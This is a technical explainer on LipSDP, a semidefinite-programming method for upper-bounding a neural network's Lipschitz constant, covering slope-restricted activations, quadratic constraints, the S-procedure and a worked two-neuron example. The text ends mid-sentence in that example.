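# LipSDP: bounding a neural network's Lipschitz constant with semidefinite programming

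## Lipschitz constants and the product-of-norms bound

The Lipschitz constant of a neural network is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is 5, then moving the input by a distance of 0.1 from any starting point moves the output by at most 0.5. LipSDP, a method from 2019, computes a provable upper bound on this constant by solving a semidefinite program (SDP), a type of convex optimization problem. An older and simpler upper bound is the product of the norms of the network's weight matrices, but it is often far too large. LipSDP aims to give a tighter bound that is still guaranteed to hold.

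### The network and its Lipschitz constant

A feed-forward network passes its input $x$ through $\ell$ hidden layers and then through a final linear layer:

$$x^0 = x, \qquad x^{k+1} = \phi(W^k x^k + b^k) \ \text{ for } k = 0, \dots, \ell-1, \qquad f(x) = W^\ell x^\ell + b^\ell .$$

The superscripts number the layers and are not powers. Each $W^k$ is a weight matrix and each $b^k$ is a bias vector, all fixed after training. The function $\phi$ applies the same scalar activation function to each coordinate separately. Each coordinate of $x^1, \dots, x^\ell$ is the output of one hidden neuron. A "two-layer" network has two weight matrices and therefore one hidden layer.

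The most common activation function is the ReLU, $\max(0, t)$, which has slope 0 for negative inputs and slope 1 for positive ones. The hyperbolic tangent also keeps its slope between 0 and 1, and that range is the standard assumption in what follows. The sigmoid meets it, with a maximum slope of 1/4, but GELU and Swish, two popular smooth relatives of the ReLU, have maximum slopes of about 1.13 and 1.1 (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*).

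The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le L\,\|x - y\| \quad \text{for all inputs } x \text{ and } y,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the ordinary Euclidean length. This is a worst case over the whole input space, including inputs that look nothing like the data on which anyone would run the network.

The spectral norm $\|W\|_2$ of a matrix $W$ is the greatest length that $Wz$ can have when $z$ has length 1. $W$ maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid (possibly flattened), and $\|W\|_2$ is the length of the ellipsoid's longest half-axis, which equals the largest singular value of $W$. An affine layer $Wx + b$ has Lipschitz constant exactly $\|W\|_2$, because the bias cancels when one output is subtracted from another.

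### The product bound and why it overshoots

Take two inputs $x$ and $y$ and follow the distance between them through the network. In each hidden layer,

$$\|x^{k+1} - y^{k+1}\| \;\le\; \|W^k(x^k - y^k)\| \;\le\; \|W^k\|_2\,\|x^k - y^k\| .$$

The first inequality holds because an activation with slopes between 0 and 1 never widens the gap in any coordinate, and the second is the definition of the spectral norm. Chaining the $\ell$ hidden layers and adding the output layer gives the product bound:

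$$L \;\le\; \|W^\ell\|_2 \,\|W^{\ell-1}\|_2 \cdots \|W^0\|_2 .$$

An activation with a steeper maximum slope multiplies the bound by that slope at each layer. The bound takes little compute because it needs only one spectral norm per matrix. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call it the trivial bound in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*.

A small ReLU network without biases is enough to see it fail to be tight. Let

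$$W^0 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices have spectral norm 3, so the product bound is 9. But the network computes $(3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\ 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$, which has Lipschitz constant 3. The first layer stretches the first coordinate most and the second layer stretches the second coordinate most, so no change of input is stretched by a factor of 3 in both layers.

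Rescaling the weights removes the error in this network. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(ct) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ for positive $c$, dividing the first neuron's incoming weight by 3 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 3 leaves the function unchanged. The matrices become the identity and three times the identity, and the product bound drops to 3. Multiplying the incoming weight by 100 and dividing the outgoing weight by 100 instead raises the bound to 900, again without changing the function. Kuang and colleagues prove that any ReLU network has an equivalent network whose product bound is arbitrarily large, so the bound depends partly on the choice of weights and not only on the function they compute.

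Rescaling is not always a cure, however. Consider a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1).$$

Its graph is flat up to $x = -1$, rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$, and is flat again afterwards, so $L = 1$. The weight matrices are the column $(1, 1)$ and the row $(1, -1)$, each of norm $\sqrt 2$, so the product bound is 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no positive rescaling of the two neurons lowers this bound. The first layer sends every change of input along the direction $(1, 1)$, which the second layer maps to zero, while the second layer stretches the direction $(1, -1)$ most. The ReLUs can bring the first direction at most halfway towards the second, by switching off the second neuron and so turning $(1, 1)$ into $(1, 0)$.

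In general, the product bound is exact only if every activation layer maps the direction of one matrix's longest output onto the direction that the next matrix stretches most, as Scaman and Virmaux (2018) show in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*. An activation layer can only scale each coordinate by a factor between 0 and 1, which limits how well it can align the two directions. If the directions are independent and random in a high-dimensional space, the largest overlap comes from keeping the coordinates where their signs agree and zeroing the others, and this overlap tends to $1/\pi$. With five weight matrices and four activation layers between them, the product bound is then too large by a factor of $\pi^4$, or nearly 100. This calculation assumes that each matrix has one singular value much larger than the rest, and the directions in a trained network are not independent,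 so Scaman and Virmaux treat $\pi^4$ as the most improvement one could hope for.

The product bound can also be loose for reasons other than misalignment. Kuang and colleagues give the example $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(1000x))$, for which the product bound is a million. The inner ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the outer one always outputs 0 and the true constant is 0.

### What a bound is for, and why it must be sound

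In classification, a Lipschitz constant turns the gap between the two highest class scores into a distance within which no perturbation can change the predicted class (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*). In control, a Lipschitz bound on a neural network in a feedback loop can prove the loop stable by a small-gain argument, which requires the amplification around the whole loop to stay below 1. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) notes that this test scales to very deep networks but can be highly conservative.

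The classification case makes it easy to see what goes wrong with a bad number. Let $m$ be the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. The difference between two scores can change by at most $\sqrt 2$ times the distance that the whole score vector moves, so the prediction is safe within a radius of

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt 2\, L}.$$

When the first example network is used as a two-class classifier, the input $(1, 0)$ gets scores of 3 and 0, so $m = 3$. With the true constant, $L = 3$, the formula gives a radius of about 0.71, which is exactly the distance to the nearest point where the two scores tie. With the product bound of 9, the radius shrinks to 0.24, which is smaller than necessary but still safe. If an estimator reported $L = 1$, the radius would grow to 2.12 and the certificate would be false, because the circle would include the point $(0, 1)$, which the network assigns to the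 other class.

A method is sound if the upper bound it reports is never below the true Lipschitz constant $L$. Only sound methods yield certificates, because a certificate must cover every input, including those nobody tested, and an estimate that is close on average does not guarantee that. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) also distinguishes upper bounds from heuristic estimators with no provable guarantee. One such estimator is the steepest slope found at a sample of inputs, which is a lower bound on $L$ and so cannot serve as a certificate.

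Even the product bound can be unsound when computed numerically. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that power iteration, the usual way to compute a spectral norm, approaches the norm from below, so it can underestimate the norm. Murray recommends Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. Rounding can also invalidate certificates, because the theory assumes exact real arithmetic and actual networks round. On three image classifiers, Murray found false certificates caused by rounding alone, though for normally trained models only at radii of around a millionth or less.

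A sound bound will usually overestimate the Lipschitz constant, because computing the exact value is NP-hard (no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP). Scaman and Virmaux proved that this holds even for two-layer ReLU networks, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to other norms.

### Semidefinite matrices and semidefinite programs

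A symmetric matrix $M$ is positive semidefinite, written $M \succeq 0$, if $z^\top M z \ge 0$ for every vector $z$. It is negative semidefinite, written $M \preceq 0$, if $z^\top M z \le 0$ for every $z$, which is the same as $-M \succeq 0$. In the 2-by-2 case

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ b & c \end{pmatrix}, \qquad z^\top M z = a z_1^2 + 2b z_1 z_2 + c z_2^2,$$

and this expression is nonnegative for all $z$ exactly when $a \ge 0$, $c \ge 0$ and $ac \ge b^2$. Positive entries do not suffice. With $a = c = 1$ and $b = 2$, the vector $z = (1, -1)$ gives $-2$.

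Suppose now that the entries of the matrix contain unknowns, and that these enter linearly: constants and multiples of the unknowns may appear, but no squares or products of them. Requiring such a matrix to be positive (or negative) semidefinite is a linear matrix inequality, or LMI. A semidefinite program, or SDP, minimizes a linear function of the unknowns subject to LMIs. Here is one with two unknowns, $\rho$ and $\lambda$:

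$$\text{minimize } \rho \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{pmatrix} \rho & \lambda \\ \lambda & 2\lambda - 1 \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

The constraint amounts to $\lambda > 1/2$ and $\rho \ge \lambda^2/(2\lambda - 1)$ by the 2-by-2 test. The smallest permitted $\rho$ is 4/3 at $\lambda = 2$ and 1.8 at $\lambda = 0.6$, and it reaches its minimum of 1 at $\lambda = 1$. The boundary of the permitted region is a curve even though every entry of the matrix is linear in the unknowns, so SDPs can express conditions that no finite list of linear inequalities could.

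LipSDP relies on two properties of these problems. First, a single LMI stands for infinitely many ordinary inequalities, one for each vector $z$, so one matrix condition can express a statement about all pairs of inputs to a network. Second, the problems are convex. If two choices of the unknowns satisfy an LMI, so does every weighted average of them, and every local minimum is therefore global. *Semidefinite Programming* (Vandenberghe and Boyd, 1996), the classic survey, describes algorithms whose running time, for a given accuracy, grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

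The spectral norm is itself the answer to an SDP. For a matrix $A$, it is the smallest $t$ for which

$$\begin{pmatrix} tI & A \\ A^\top & tI \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

Solving one small SDP per layer and multiplying the results gives the product bound, but this method ignores the signal's direction as it passes from one layer to the next.

LipSDP analyzes the layers together. Mahyar Fazlyab, Alexander Robey, Hamed Hassani, Manfred Morari and George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania introduced it in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (NeurIPS 2019). The method replaces each activation function with a quadratic inequality that the function satisfies for every pair of inputs. It then looks for nonnegative weights such that the weighted sum of these inequalities implies $\|f(x) - f(y)\|^2 \le \rho\,\|x - y\|^2$. Finding the weights that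 permit the smallest $\rho$ is a semidefinite program, and $\sqrt{\rho}$ is the resulting upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

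## How an activation function becomes a quadratic constraint

The only thing LipSDP uses about an activation function is how steep its chords can be. A chord is the straight line between two points on the function's graph. A scalar function $\varphi$ is slope-restricted on $[\alpha, \beta]$ if every chord has a slope between $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$\alpha \;\le\; \frac{\varphi(u) - \varphi(v)}{u - v} \;\le\; \beta \qquad \text{for all } u \ne v .$$

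Here $u$ and $v$ are values that can enter the same neuron's activation function for two different network inputs. The definition uses chords because the ReLU has no derivative at 0. For a differentiable function, a chord's slope is the average of the derivative between its endpoints, so the smallest and largest derivatives can serve as $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Fazlyab and colleagues also require $0 \le \alpha < \beta$, which excludes some popular activations, as the cases below show.

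### From two slope bounds to one inequality

Write $\Delta u = u - v$ and $\Delta\varphi = \varphi(u) - \varphi(v)$ for the increments, and $s = \Delta\varphi/\Delta u$ for the slope of the chord. The number $s$ lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ exactly when

$$(s - \alpha)(s - \beta) \le 0,$$

because the product is positive if $s$ lies above both numbers or below both. Multiplying by $(\Delta u)^2$, which is positive, removes the fraction:

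$$(\Delta\varphi - \alpha\,\Delta u)(\Delta\varphi - \beta\,\Delta u) \le 0 .$$

This version also covers the case $\Delta u = 0$, where both increments vanish. Expanding the product and multiplying by $-2$ gives

$$-2\alpha\beta\,(\Delta u)^2 + 2(\alpha+\beta)\,\Delta u\,\Delta\varphi - 2(\Delta\varphi)^2 \ge 0,$$

which in matrix form is

$$\begin{pmatrix} \Delta u \\ \Delta\varphi \end{pmatrix}^{\!\top} \begin{pmatrix} -2\alpha\beta & \alpha+\beta \\ \alpha+\beta & -2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \Delta u \\ \Delta\varphi \end{pmatrix} \ge 0 .$$

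The factor of 2 only keeps fractions out of the matrix. For the range $[0, 1]$ the matrix has the entries 0, 1, 1 and $-2$, and the inequality simplifies to

$$(\Delta\varphi)^2 \le \Delta u\,\Delta\varphi .$$

For example, the ReLU chord from $-1$ to $3$ has $\Delta u = 4$ and $\Delta\varphi = 3$, so $(\Delta\varphi)^2 = 9$ is at most $\Delta u\,\Delta\varphi = 12$. Conversely, if two increments with $\Delta u \neq 0$ satisfy the quadratic inequality, their ratio $\Delta\varphi/\Delta u$ lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The inequality is therefore equivalent to the two slope bounds it replaces.

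An incremental quadratic constraint is any inequality of this kind, with some symmetric matrix in the middle, that a function's increments satisfy for every pair of inputs. The function can have many inputs and outputs. Fazlyab and colleagues give the example of softmax, which turns a vector of scores into probabilities. Each output depends on all the inputs, so softmax has no slope in the scalar sense. But it is the gradient of a convex function, and its increments satisfy $\|\Delta\phi\|^2 \le \Delta u^\top \Delta\phi$, the vector version of the inequality for $[0, 1]$. They also treat a scalar activation with slopes in $[0, 1]$ as the derivative of a convex function whose curvature is at most 1.

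### Which pairs of increments the inequality allows

On a graph with $\Delta u$ on the horizontal axis and $\Delta\varphi$ on the vertical axis, the inequality allows the points between the lines of slope $\alpha$ and $\beta$ through the origin. These points form a double wedge that meets at the origin. For the range $[0, 1]$, one wedge lies between the horizontal axis and the diagonal in the upper right quadrant, and the other is its reflection through the origin, in the lower left. In this case, if a neuron's input rises by 2, its output can rise by at most 2 and cannot fall.

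A ReLU can reach every point of this double wedge. Over an interval of length 2, $\Delta\varphi$ is 0 if the interval ends at 0, 2 if it starts at 0, and takes every value in between as the interval slides across the kink. The difference between a ReLU's two inputs therefore implies no tighter bound on the difference between its outputs. For tanh, the wedge includes points that the function cannot reach. The largest rise of tanh over an interval of length 2 is $2\tanh(1) \approx 1.52$, and no interval gives a rise of 2 or more because the outputs stay between $-1$ and 1, but the inequality allows $\Delta\varphi = 100$ when $\Delta u = 100$.

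For both functions, the inequality does not depend on where on the curve the two points lie. For example, a ReLU gives $\Delta\varphi = 2$ for $u = 5$ and $v = 3$, but $\Delta\varphi = 0$ for $u = -3$ and $v = -5$, because it outputs 0 at both points. The constraint is the same for both pairs because both have $\Delta u = 2$.

The bias disappears along with the location, because it adds the same amount to both of the neuron's inputs and cancels in their difference. Two networks with the same weights but different biases therefore have identical constraints, and any bound derived from those constraints has to cover the worst choice of biases. This helps when training networks with a prescribed Lipschitz bound. *LipKernel* (Pauli, Wang and colleagues, 2024) leaves the biases free, because no choice of bias can break the guarantee.

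*Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) tightens the constraint by restricting the network's inputs to a bounded region. It computes an interval containing every value each neuron can receive from that region, and takes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the slopes on that interval alone. For a tanh neuron whose input stays between 1 and 2, the slope range shrinks from $[0, 1]$ to about $[0.07, 0.42]$. For a ReLU whose input stays positive, $\alpha = \beta = 1$, and the inequality becomes $(\Delta\varphi - \Delta u)^2 \le 0$, which forces $\Delta\varphi = \Delta u$. Biases matter again in this version because they shift the intervals. The resulting bound holds only for pairs of inputs inside the chosen region.

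### What monotonicity adds

The product bound uses only the fact that an activation is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never enlarges a difference. This is equivalent to a slope range of $[-1, 1]$, for which the quadratic inequality is $(\Delta\varphi)^2 \le (\Delta u)^2$. This inequality has no cross term $\Delta u\,\Delta\varphi$, so it does not constrain whether the output moves in the same direction as the input. Raising the lower limit from $-1$ to $0$ adds the fact that the function is monotone, meaning that its output never falls when its input rises.

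Kuang and colleagues show the difference with a network of two neurons,

$$f(x) = \varphi(\mu x) - \varphi(\lambda x), \qquad \mu > \lambda > 0 .$$

If $x$ increases by 1, the neurons' inputs increase by $\mu$ and $\lambda$. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the slopes of the two chords. The output then changes by

$$s_1\mu - s_2\lambda .$$

With both slopes in $[0, 1]$, this number lies between $-\lambda$ and $\mu$, so its absolute value is at most $\mu$. With both slopes in $[-1, 1]$, choosing $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = -1$ gives $\mu + \lambda$. For $\mu = 3$ and $\lambda = 2$, monotonicity lowers the bound from 5 to 3.

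Neither number can be improved if the biases are unknown. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 4)$ has slope 3 between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, where the second neuron is still off. The absolute value is 1-Lipschitz but not monotone, and $|3x| - |2x - 4|$ has slope $3 + 2 = 5$ on the same interval, because the second term decreases there and subtracting it adds to the slope. Monotonicity prevents a neuron from reversing direction in this way.

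Monotonicity tightens the bound in this example only because the minus sign makes the two neurons' contributions to the output partly cancel. For $\varphi(\mu x) + \varphi(\lambda x)$, both assumptions give a bound of $\mu + \lambda$, because the worst case has both slopes equal to 1.

### Slope ranges of common activations

A valid range must contain the slope of every chord, and the tightest range is the smallest such interval. GELU multiplies its input $t$ by $\Phi(t)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Swish multiplies $t$ by the sigmoid of $t$. The limits for GELU and Swish in the table are rounded outward because rounding inward would make the ranges invalid.

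| Activation | Formula | Tightest slope range | Meets the 2019 condition $\alpha \ge 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, t)$ | $[0, 1]$ | yes |
| tanh | $\tanh t$ | $[0, 1]$ | yes |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{-t})$ | $[0, 1/4]$ | yes |
| Leaky ReLU | $\max(at, t)$ with $0 < a < 1$ | $[a, 1]$ | yes |
| GELU | $t\,\Phi(t)$ | $[-0.129, 1.129]$ | no |
| Swish | $t/(1+e^{-t})$ | $[-0.100, 1.100]$ | no |
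| MaxMin | sorts its inputs in pairs | none | not applicable |

For the sigmoid, Fazlyab and colleagues use the slope range $[0, 1]$, which is valid but four times as wide as the tight range, $[0, 1/4]$. The sigmoid is $1/4$ times a function with slopes in $[0, 1]$, and this factor of $1/4$ can move into the next weight matrix. Using $[0, 1]$ therefore makes the LipSDP bound 4 times larger for each hidden layer. For a network with five hidden layers, both ranges give sound bounds, but the bound from $[0, 1]$ is exactly $4^5 = 1024$ times as large.

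The leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a fraction $a$, so its output changes by at least $a$ times the change in its input. This makes its double wedge narrower than the ReLU's. The slope range $[0, 1]$ is still valid, but it includes slopes below $a$, which no chord of the function has.

The slope ranges of GELU and Swish take more work to derive. The derivative of the GELU is $g(t) = \Phi(t) + t\,p(t)$, where $p$ is the standard normal density. *Aggregation Buffer* (2025) finds its maximum from the second derivative, $p(t)(2 - t^2)$, which is zero at $t = \pm\sqrt 2$. The maximum is about 1.129, at $+\sqrt 2$. Since $g(-t) = 1 - g(t)$, the minimum is about $1 - 1.129 = -0.129$, at $-\sqrt 2$. Luo and colleagues use the same symmetry for Swish, whose slope therefore has a minimum of about $-0.0998$. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) lists the same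 ranges for both functions.

These functions contradict the remark by Fazlyab and colleagues that all activation functions used in deep learning satisfy their definition, which asks for $\alpha \ge 0$. The quadratic inequality survives, because its derivation never used the sign of $\alpha$. Hashemi and colleagues accordingly state the constraint for differentiable activations with no condition on the sign. Since $\alpha + \beta = 1$ for both GELU and Swish, their constraints differ from the ReLU's only in the top left entry of the matrix. For GELU, the inequality is

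$$(\Delta\varphi)^2 \le \Delta u\,\Delta\varphi + 0.146\,(\Delta u)^2,$$

which is the ReLU's inequality with a little slack.

Leaving out the slack would make the method unsound. For the one-neuron network $f(x) = \mathrm{GELU}(x)$, assuming slopes in $[0, 1]$ would give a bound of 1, which is below the true Lipschitz constant of about 1.129.

MaxMin is not slope-restricted. It replaces each pair of inputs $(u_1, u_2)$ with $(\max(u_1, u_2), \min(u_1, u_2))$. Moving from $(0, 1)$ to $(0, 3)$ raises the first output from 1 to 3 while the first input stays at 0, so no finite slope bound can hold. MaxMin is still 1-Lipschitz as a map from vectors to vectors, so the product bound applies, but LipSDP does not apply directly. Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024) derive separate constraints for it in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*.

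### Combining the neurons with a diagonal multiplier

A network with $n$ hidden neurons has $n$ of these inequalities, one per neuron. Collect the neurons' input increments, across all hidden layers, in a vector $\Delta u$ and their output increments in a vector $\Delta\phi$. Multiply the $i$-th inequality by a weight $t_i \ge 0$ and add them up. The sum of nonnegative numbers is nonnegative, so

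$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i \left[ -2\alpha_i\beta_i\,(\Delta u_i)^2 + 2(\alpha_i + \beta_i)\,\Delta u_i\,\Delta\phi_i - 2(\Delta\phi_i)^2 \right] \ge 0 .$$

A negative weight would reverse its neuron's inequality and could make the sum false. If all neurons have the same slope range, the sum takes the compact form

$$\begin{pmatrix} \Delta u \\ \Delta\phi \end{pmatrix}^{\!\top} \begin{pmatrix} -2\alpha\beta\,T & (\alpha+\beta)\,T \\ (\alpha+\beta)\,T & -2T \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \Delta u \\ \Delta\phi \end{pmatrix} \ge 0, \qquad T = \mathrm{diag}(t_1, \dots, t_n).$$

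The matrix $T$ is the multiplier. It is diagonal because each weight belongs to a single neuron.

For a fixed choice of weights, the summed inequality is weaker than the separate inequalities, because slack in one neuron can offset a violation in another. Suppose two neurons with range $[0, 1]$ both have $\Delta u_i = 2$, and their output increments are 1 and 2.2. The second is impossible, since it exceeds the input increment. Up to a factor of 2, the neurons contribute $1 \cdot (2 - 1) = 1$ and $2.2 \cdot (2 - 2.2) = -0.44$. With equal weights, the sum is positive, so the impossible pair satisfies the summed inequality. With weights 1 and 3, the sum is $1 - 1.32 = -0.32$, and the inequality excludes the pair. Requiring the inequality to hold for all nonnegative weights is as strong as imposing the separate inequalities, because setting all weights but one to zero recovers each of them. This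 is why LipSDP searches over the weights instead of fixing them.

The neurons don't need to share an activation function in this step. Each term in the sum involves one neuron and its own $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$, so a network can use tanh in one layer and GELU in the next. Hashemi and colleagues state the constraint in this general form. The 2019 lemma assumes a common activation only to justify extra terms that couple pairs of neurons. Pauli, Koch and colleagues disproved that part of the lemma with a counterexample in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020), and kept the diagonal form.

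### Where the constraints come from

Control engineers had used inequalities of this kind for decades. As Kuang and colleagues note, slope restriction goes back to the Lur'e problem, which asks when a linear system stays stable in a feedback loop with a nonlinear component. An engineer may not know the component exactly but may know limits on how strongly it responds.

In *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (1997), Megretski and Rantzer turned this approach into a general framework. They describe each troublesome component of a system, such as a nonlinearity or an uncertain delay, by quadratic inequalities that its input and output signals satisfy. They then solve linear matrix inequalities to find a combination of these quadratic inequalities, with nonnegative weights, that proves the whole system stable. The quadratic inequalities are integrals over whole signals because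 the output of a component such as a delay depends on earlier inputs. An activation function's output depends only on its current input, so the integral is unnecessary. In their 1995 report of the same title, Megretski and Rantzer credit the original idea to Vladimir Yakubovich, who used and named integral quadratic constraints in the 1970s.

The same report contains the 2-by-2 matrix derived above, but uses it for nonlinearities in a sector, meaning those whose graph lies between the lines of slope $\alpha$ and $\beta$ through the origin. A sector condition compares each point on the graph with the origin, whereas slope restriction compares every pair of points. A sector condition therefore cannot bound a Lipschitz constant. For example, $t \sin^2 t$ lies between 0 and $t$, so it belongs to the sector $[0, 1]$, but its oscillations become steeper without limit as $t$ grows.

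The report also shows by example how much can depend on the choice of constraints. Megretski and Rantzer analyze a feedback loop with a saturation, a component that clips its input to the range from $-1$ to 1. With the matrix for $[0, 1]$ alone, they can prove stability for feedback gains up to about 8.12. After adding constraints that use the saturation being monotone and odd, they prove it for every positive gain, so the earlier limit came from constraints that were too weak.

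The incremental version comes from work on observers, algorithms that estimate a system's internal state from its measured outputs. Analyzing an observer's error, the difference between the true state and the estimate, depends on how much a nonlinear term can differ between two points. Açıkmeşe and Corless describe such terms by sets of multiplier matrices in their 2005 conference paper, *Observers for Systems with Nonlinearities Satisfying an Incremental Quadratic Inequality*. They also show how to combine nonlinearities of different kinds by placing their matrices in diagonal blocks, as the diagonal multiplier does for neurons. In their example, an observer estimates the speed of an underwater vehicle whose drag grows with the square of its speed. They use only the fact that the drag term never decreases as the speed increases.

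Fazlyab and colleagues took their definition of an incremental quadratic constraint from the later journal article by Açıkmeşe and Corless (2011), *Observers for systems with nonlinearities satisfying incremental quadratic constraints*. In LipSDP, the two points are the values that one neuron receives for two different inputs to the network, instead of a true state and its estimate as in observer design.

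## How the constraints become a semidefinite program

The statement that LipSDP tries to prove has the same form as the facts it starts from. Let $\Delta x = x - y$ be the increment of the network's input and $\Delta f = f(x) - f(y)$ the increment of its output. The Lipschitz constant is at most $\sqrt\rho$ exactly when

$$\|\Delta f\|^2 - \rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2 \le 0$$

for every pair of inputs. As Fazlyab and colleagues point out, this is an incremental quadratic constraint on the whole network, just as slope restriction is one on a single neuron. The task is therefore to derive one quadratic inequality from $n$ others.

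### The S-procedure

Collect the increments in one vector $z$. Let $q_1(z), \dots, q_n(z)$ be quadratic expressions that are nonnegative for every $z$ the network can produce, and let $p(z)$ be the Lipschitz expression above. Suppose that some weights $t_i \ge 0$ satisfy

$$p(z) + t_1 q_1(z) + \dots + t_n q_n(z) \le 0 \quad \text{for all vectors } z .$$

For any $z$ that the network can produce, the weighted terms are nonnegative, so $p(z) \le 0$ and the bound follows. This rule is called the S-procedure. Derinkuyu and Pınar trace it to Lur'e and Postnikov, who used it in 1944 without theoretical justification, and credit Yakubovich and his students with laying its foundations in 1971.

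The condition must hold for every vector $z$, including increments that no pair of inputs produces. This is stricter than the bound requires, but it makes the condition easy to check, because only one matrix has to be negative semidefinite.

The S-procedure gives a sufficient condition, but not always a necessary one. If there is only one known inequality and $q_1$ is positive for at least one $z$, the converse also holds: if $q_1(z) \ge 0$ implies $p(z) \le 0$, then a suitable weight exists. Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues state this converse in their 1994 book on linear matrix inequalities in control. With two or more inequalities the converse can fail, which is why the Stanford lecture slides *Linear matrix inequalities and the S-procedure* (2009) call the S-procedure "lossy".

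A single neuron is enough to show the loss. Suppose that all we know about an activation function is that it is monotone and that it never enlarges a difference:

$$\Delta u\,\Delta\varphi \ge 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (\Delta u)^2 - (\Delta\varphi)^2 \ge 0 .$$

Together these facts confine the slope to $[0, 1]$, so they imply $(\Delta\varphi)^2 - \Delta u\,\Delta\varphi \le 0$. To derive this by the S-procedure, we would need weights $t_1, t_2 \ge 0$ with

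$$(\Delta\varphi)^2 - \Delta u\,\Delta\varphi + t_1\,\Delta u\,\Delta\varphi + t_2\left[(\Delta u)^2 - (\Delta\varphi)^2\right] \le 0$$

for all $\Delta u$ and $\Delta\varphi$. Setting $\Delta\varphi = 0$ forces $t_2 = 0$, while setting $\Delta u = 0$ forces $t_2 \ge 1$. No weights work, although the implication is true. LipSDP avoids this particular loss because it starts from the combined inequality $(\Delta\varphi)^2 \le \Delta u\,\Delta\varphi$. With many neurons the S-procedure can still lose something, so a failed search for weights does not show that the Lipschitz constant exceeds $\sqrt\rho$.

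### One hidden layer

Take the network $f(x) = W^1\phi(W^0x + b^0) + b^1$, with activation slopes in $[\alpha, \beta]$. Let $\Delta\phi$ be the vector of output increments of its hidden neurons, and let $T$ be a diagonal multiplier with nonnegative entries. The matrix at the center of LipSDP is

$$M(\rho, T) = \begin{pmatrix} -\rho I - 2\,W^{0\top}(\alpha\beta T)W^0 & W^{0\top}(\alpha+\beta)T \\ (\alpha+\beta)T W^0 & W^{1\top} W^1 - 2T \end{pmatrix}.$$

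The theorem is that if $M(\rho, T) \preceq 0$ for some such $T$, then $\sqrt\rho$ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The proof takes two arbitrary inputs and stacks their increments as $z = (\Delta x, \Delta\phi)$.

1. The bias cancels, so the hidden neurons' input increments are $\Delta u = W^0\Delta x$.
2. Putting this $\Delta u$ into the weighted sum of the neurons' slope constraints gives
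$$s := -2\alpha\beta\,\Delta x^\top W^{0\top} T W^0 \Delta x + 2(\alpha+\beta)\,\Delta\phi^\top T W^0 \Delta x - 2\,\Delta\phi^\top T \Delta\phi \;\ge\; 0 .$$
3. The output layer is affine, so $\Delta f = W^1\Delta\phi$ and $\|\Delta f\|^2 = \Delta\phi^\top W^{1\top} W^1 \Delta\phi$.
4. Multiplying out the blocks of $M$ gives $z^\top M(\rho, T)\,z = s + \|\Delta f\|^2 - \rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2$.
5. If $M(\rho, T) \preceq 0$, the left side is at most 0. Since $s \ge 0$, it follows that $\|\Delta f\|^2 \le \rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2$.

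The activation function enters only in step 2, which is also the step that can fail for the coupled multipliers of 2019.

Like the slope constraints, the theorem allows a negative $\alpha$ and a different slope range for each neuron. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) states it with a separate $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ for each neuron $i$. In $M$, this replaces $\alpha\beta\,T$ and $(\alpha+\beta)\,T$ with diagonal matrices whose entries are $\alpha_i\beta_i t_i$ and $(\alpha_i+\beta_i)t_i$.

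### A two-neuron network by hand

Pauli and colleagues use a small network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output, whose weights are

$$W^0 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices have spectral norm $\sqrt 2$, so the product bound is 2. For slopes in $[0, 1]$ and $T = \mathrm{diag}(t_1, t_2)$, the LipSDP matrix is

$$M(\rho, T) = \begin{pmatrix} -\rho & -t_1 & -t_2 \\ -t_1 & 1 - 2t_1 & -1 \\ -t_2 & -1 & 1 - 2t_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

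With $\rho = 1$ and $t_1 = t_2 = 1$, every entry equals $-1$. For any vector $z$,

$$z^\top M(1, I)\,z = -(z_1 + z_2 + z_3)^2 \le 0,$$

so $M$ is negative semidefinite and the Lipschitz constant is at most 1, half the product bound. Written out in increments, with $\Delta\varphi_1$ and $\Delta\varphi_2$ for the two neurons, the certificate is the identity

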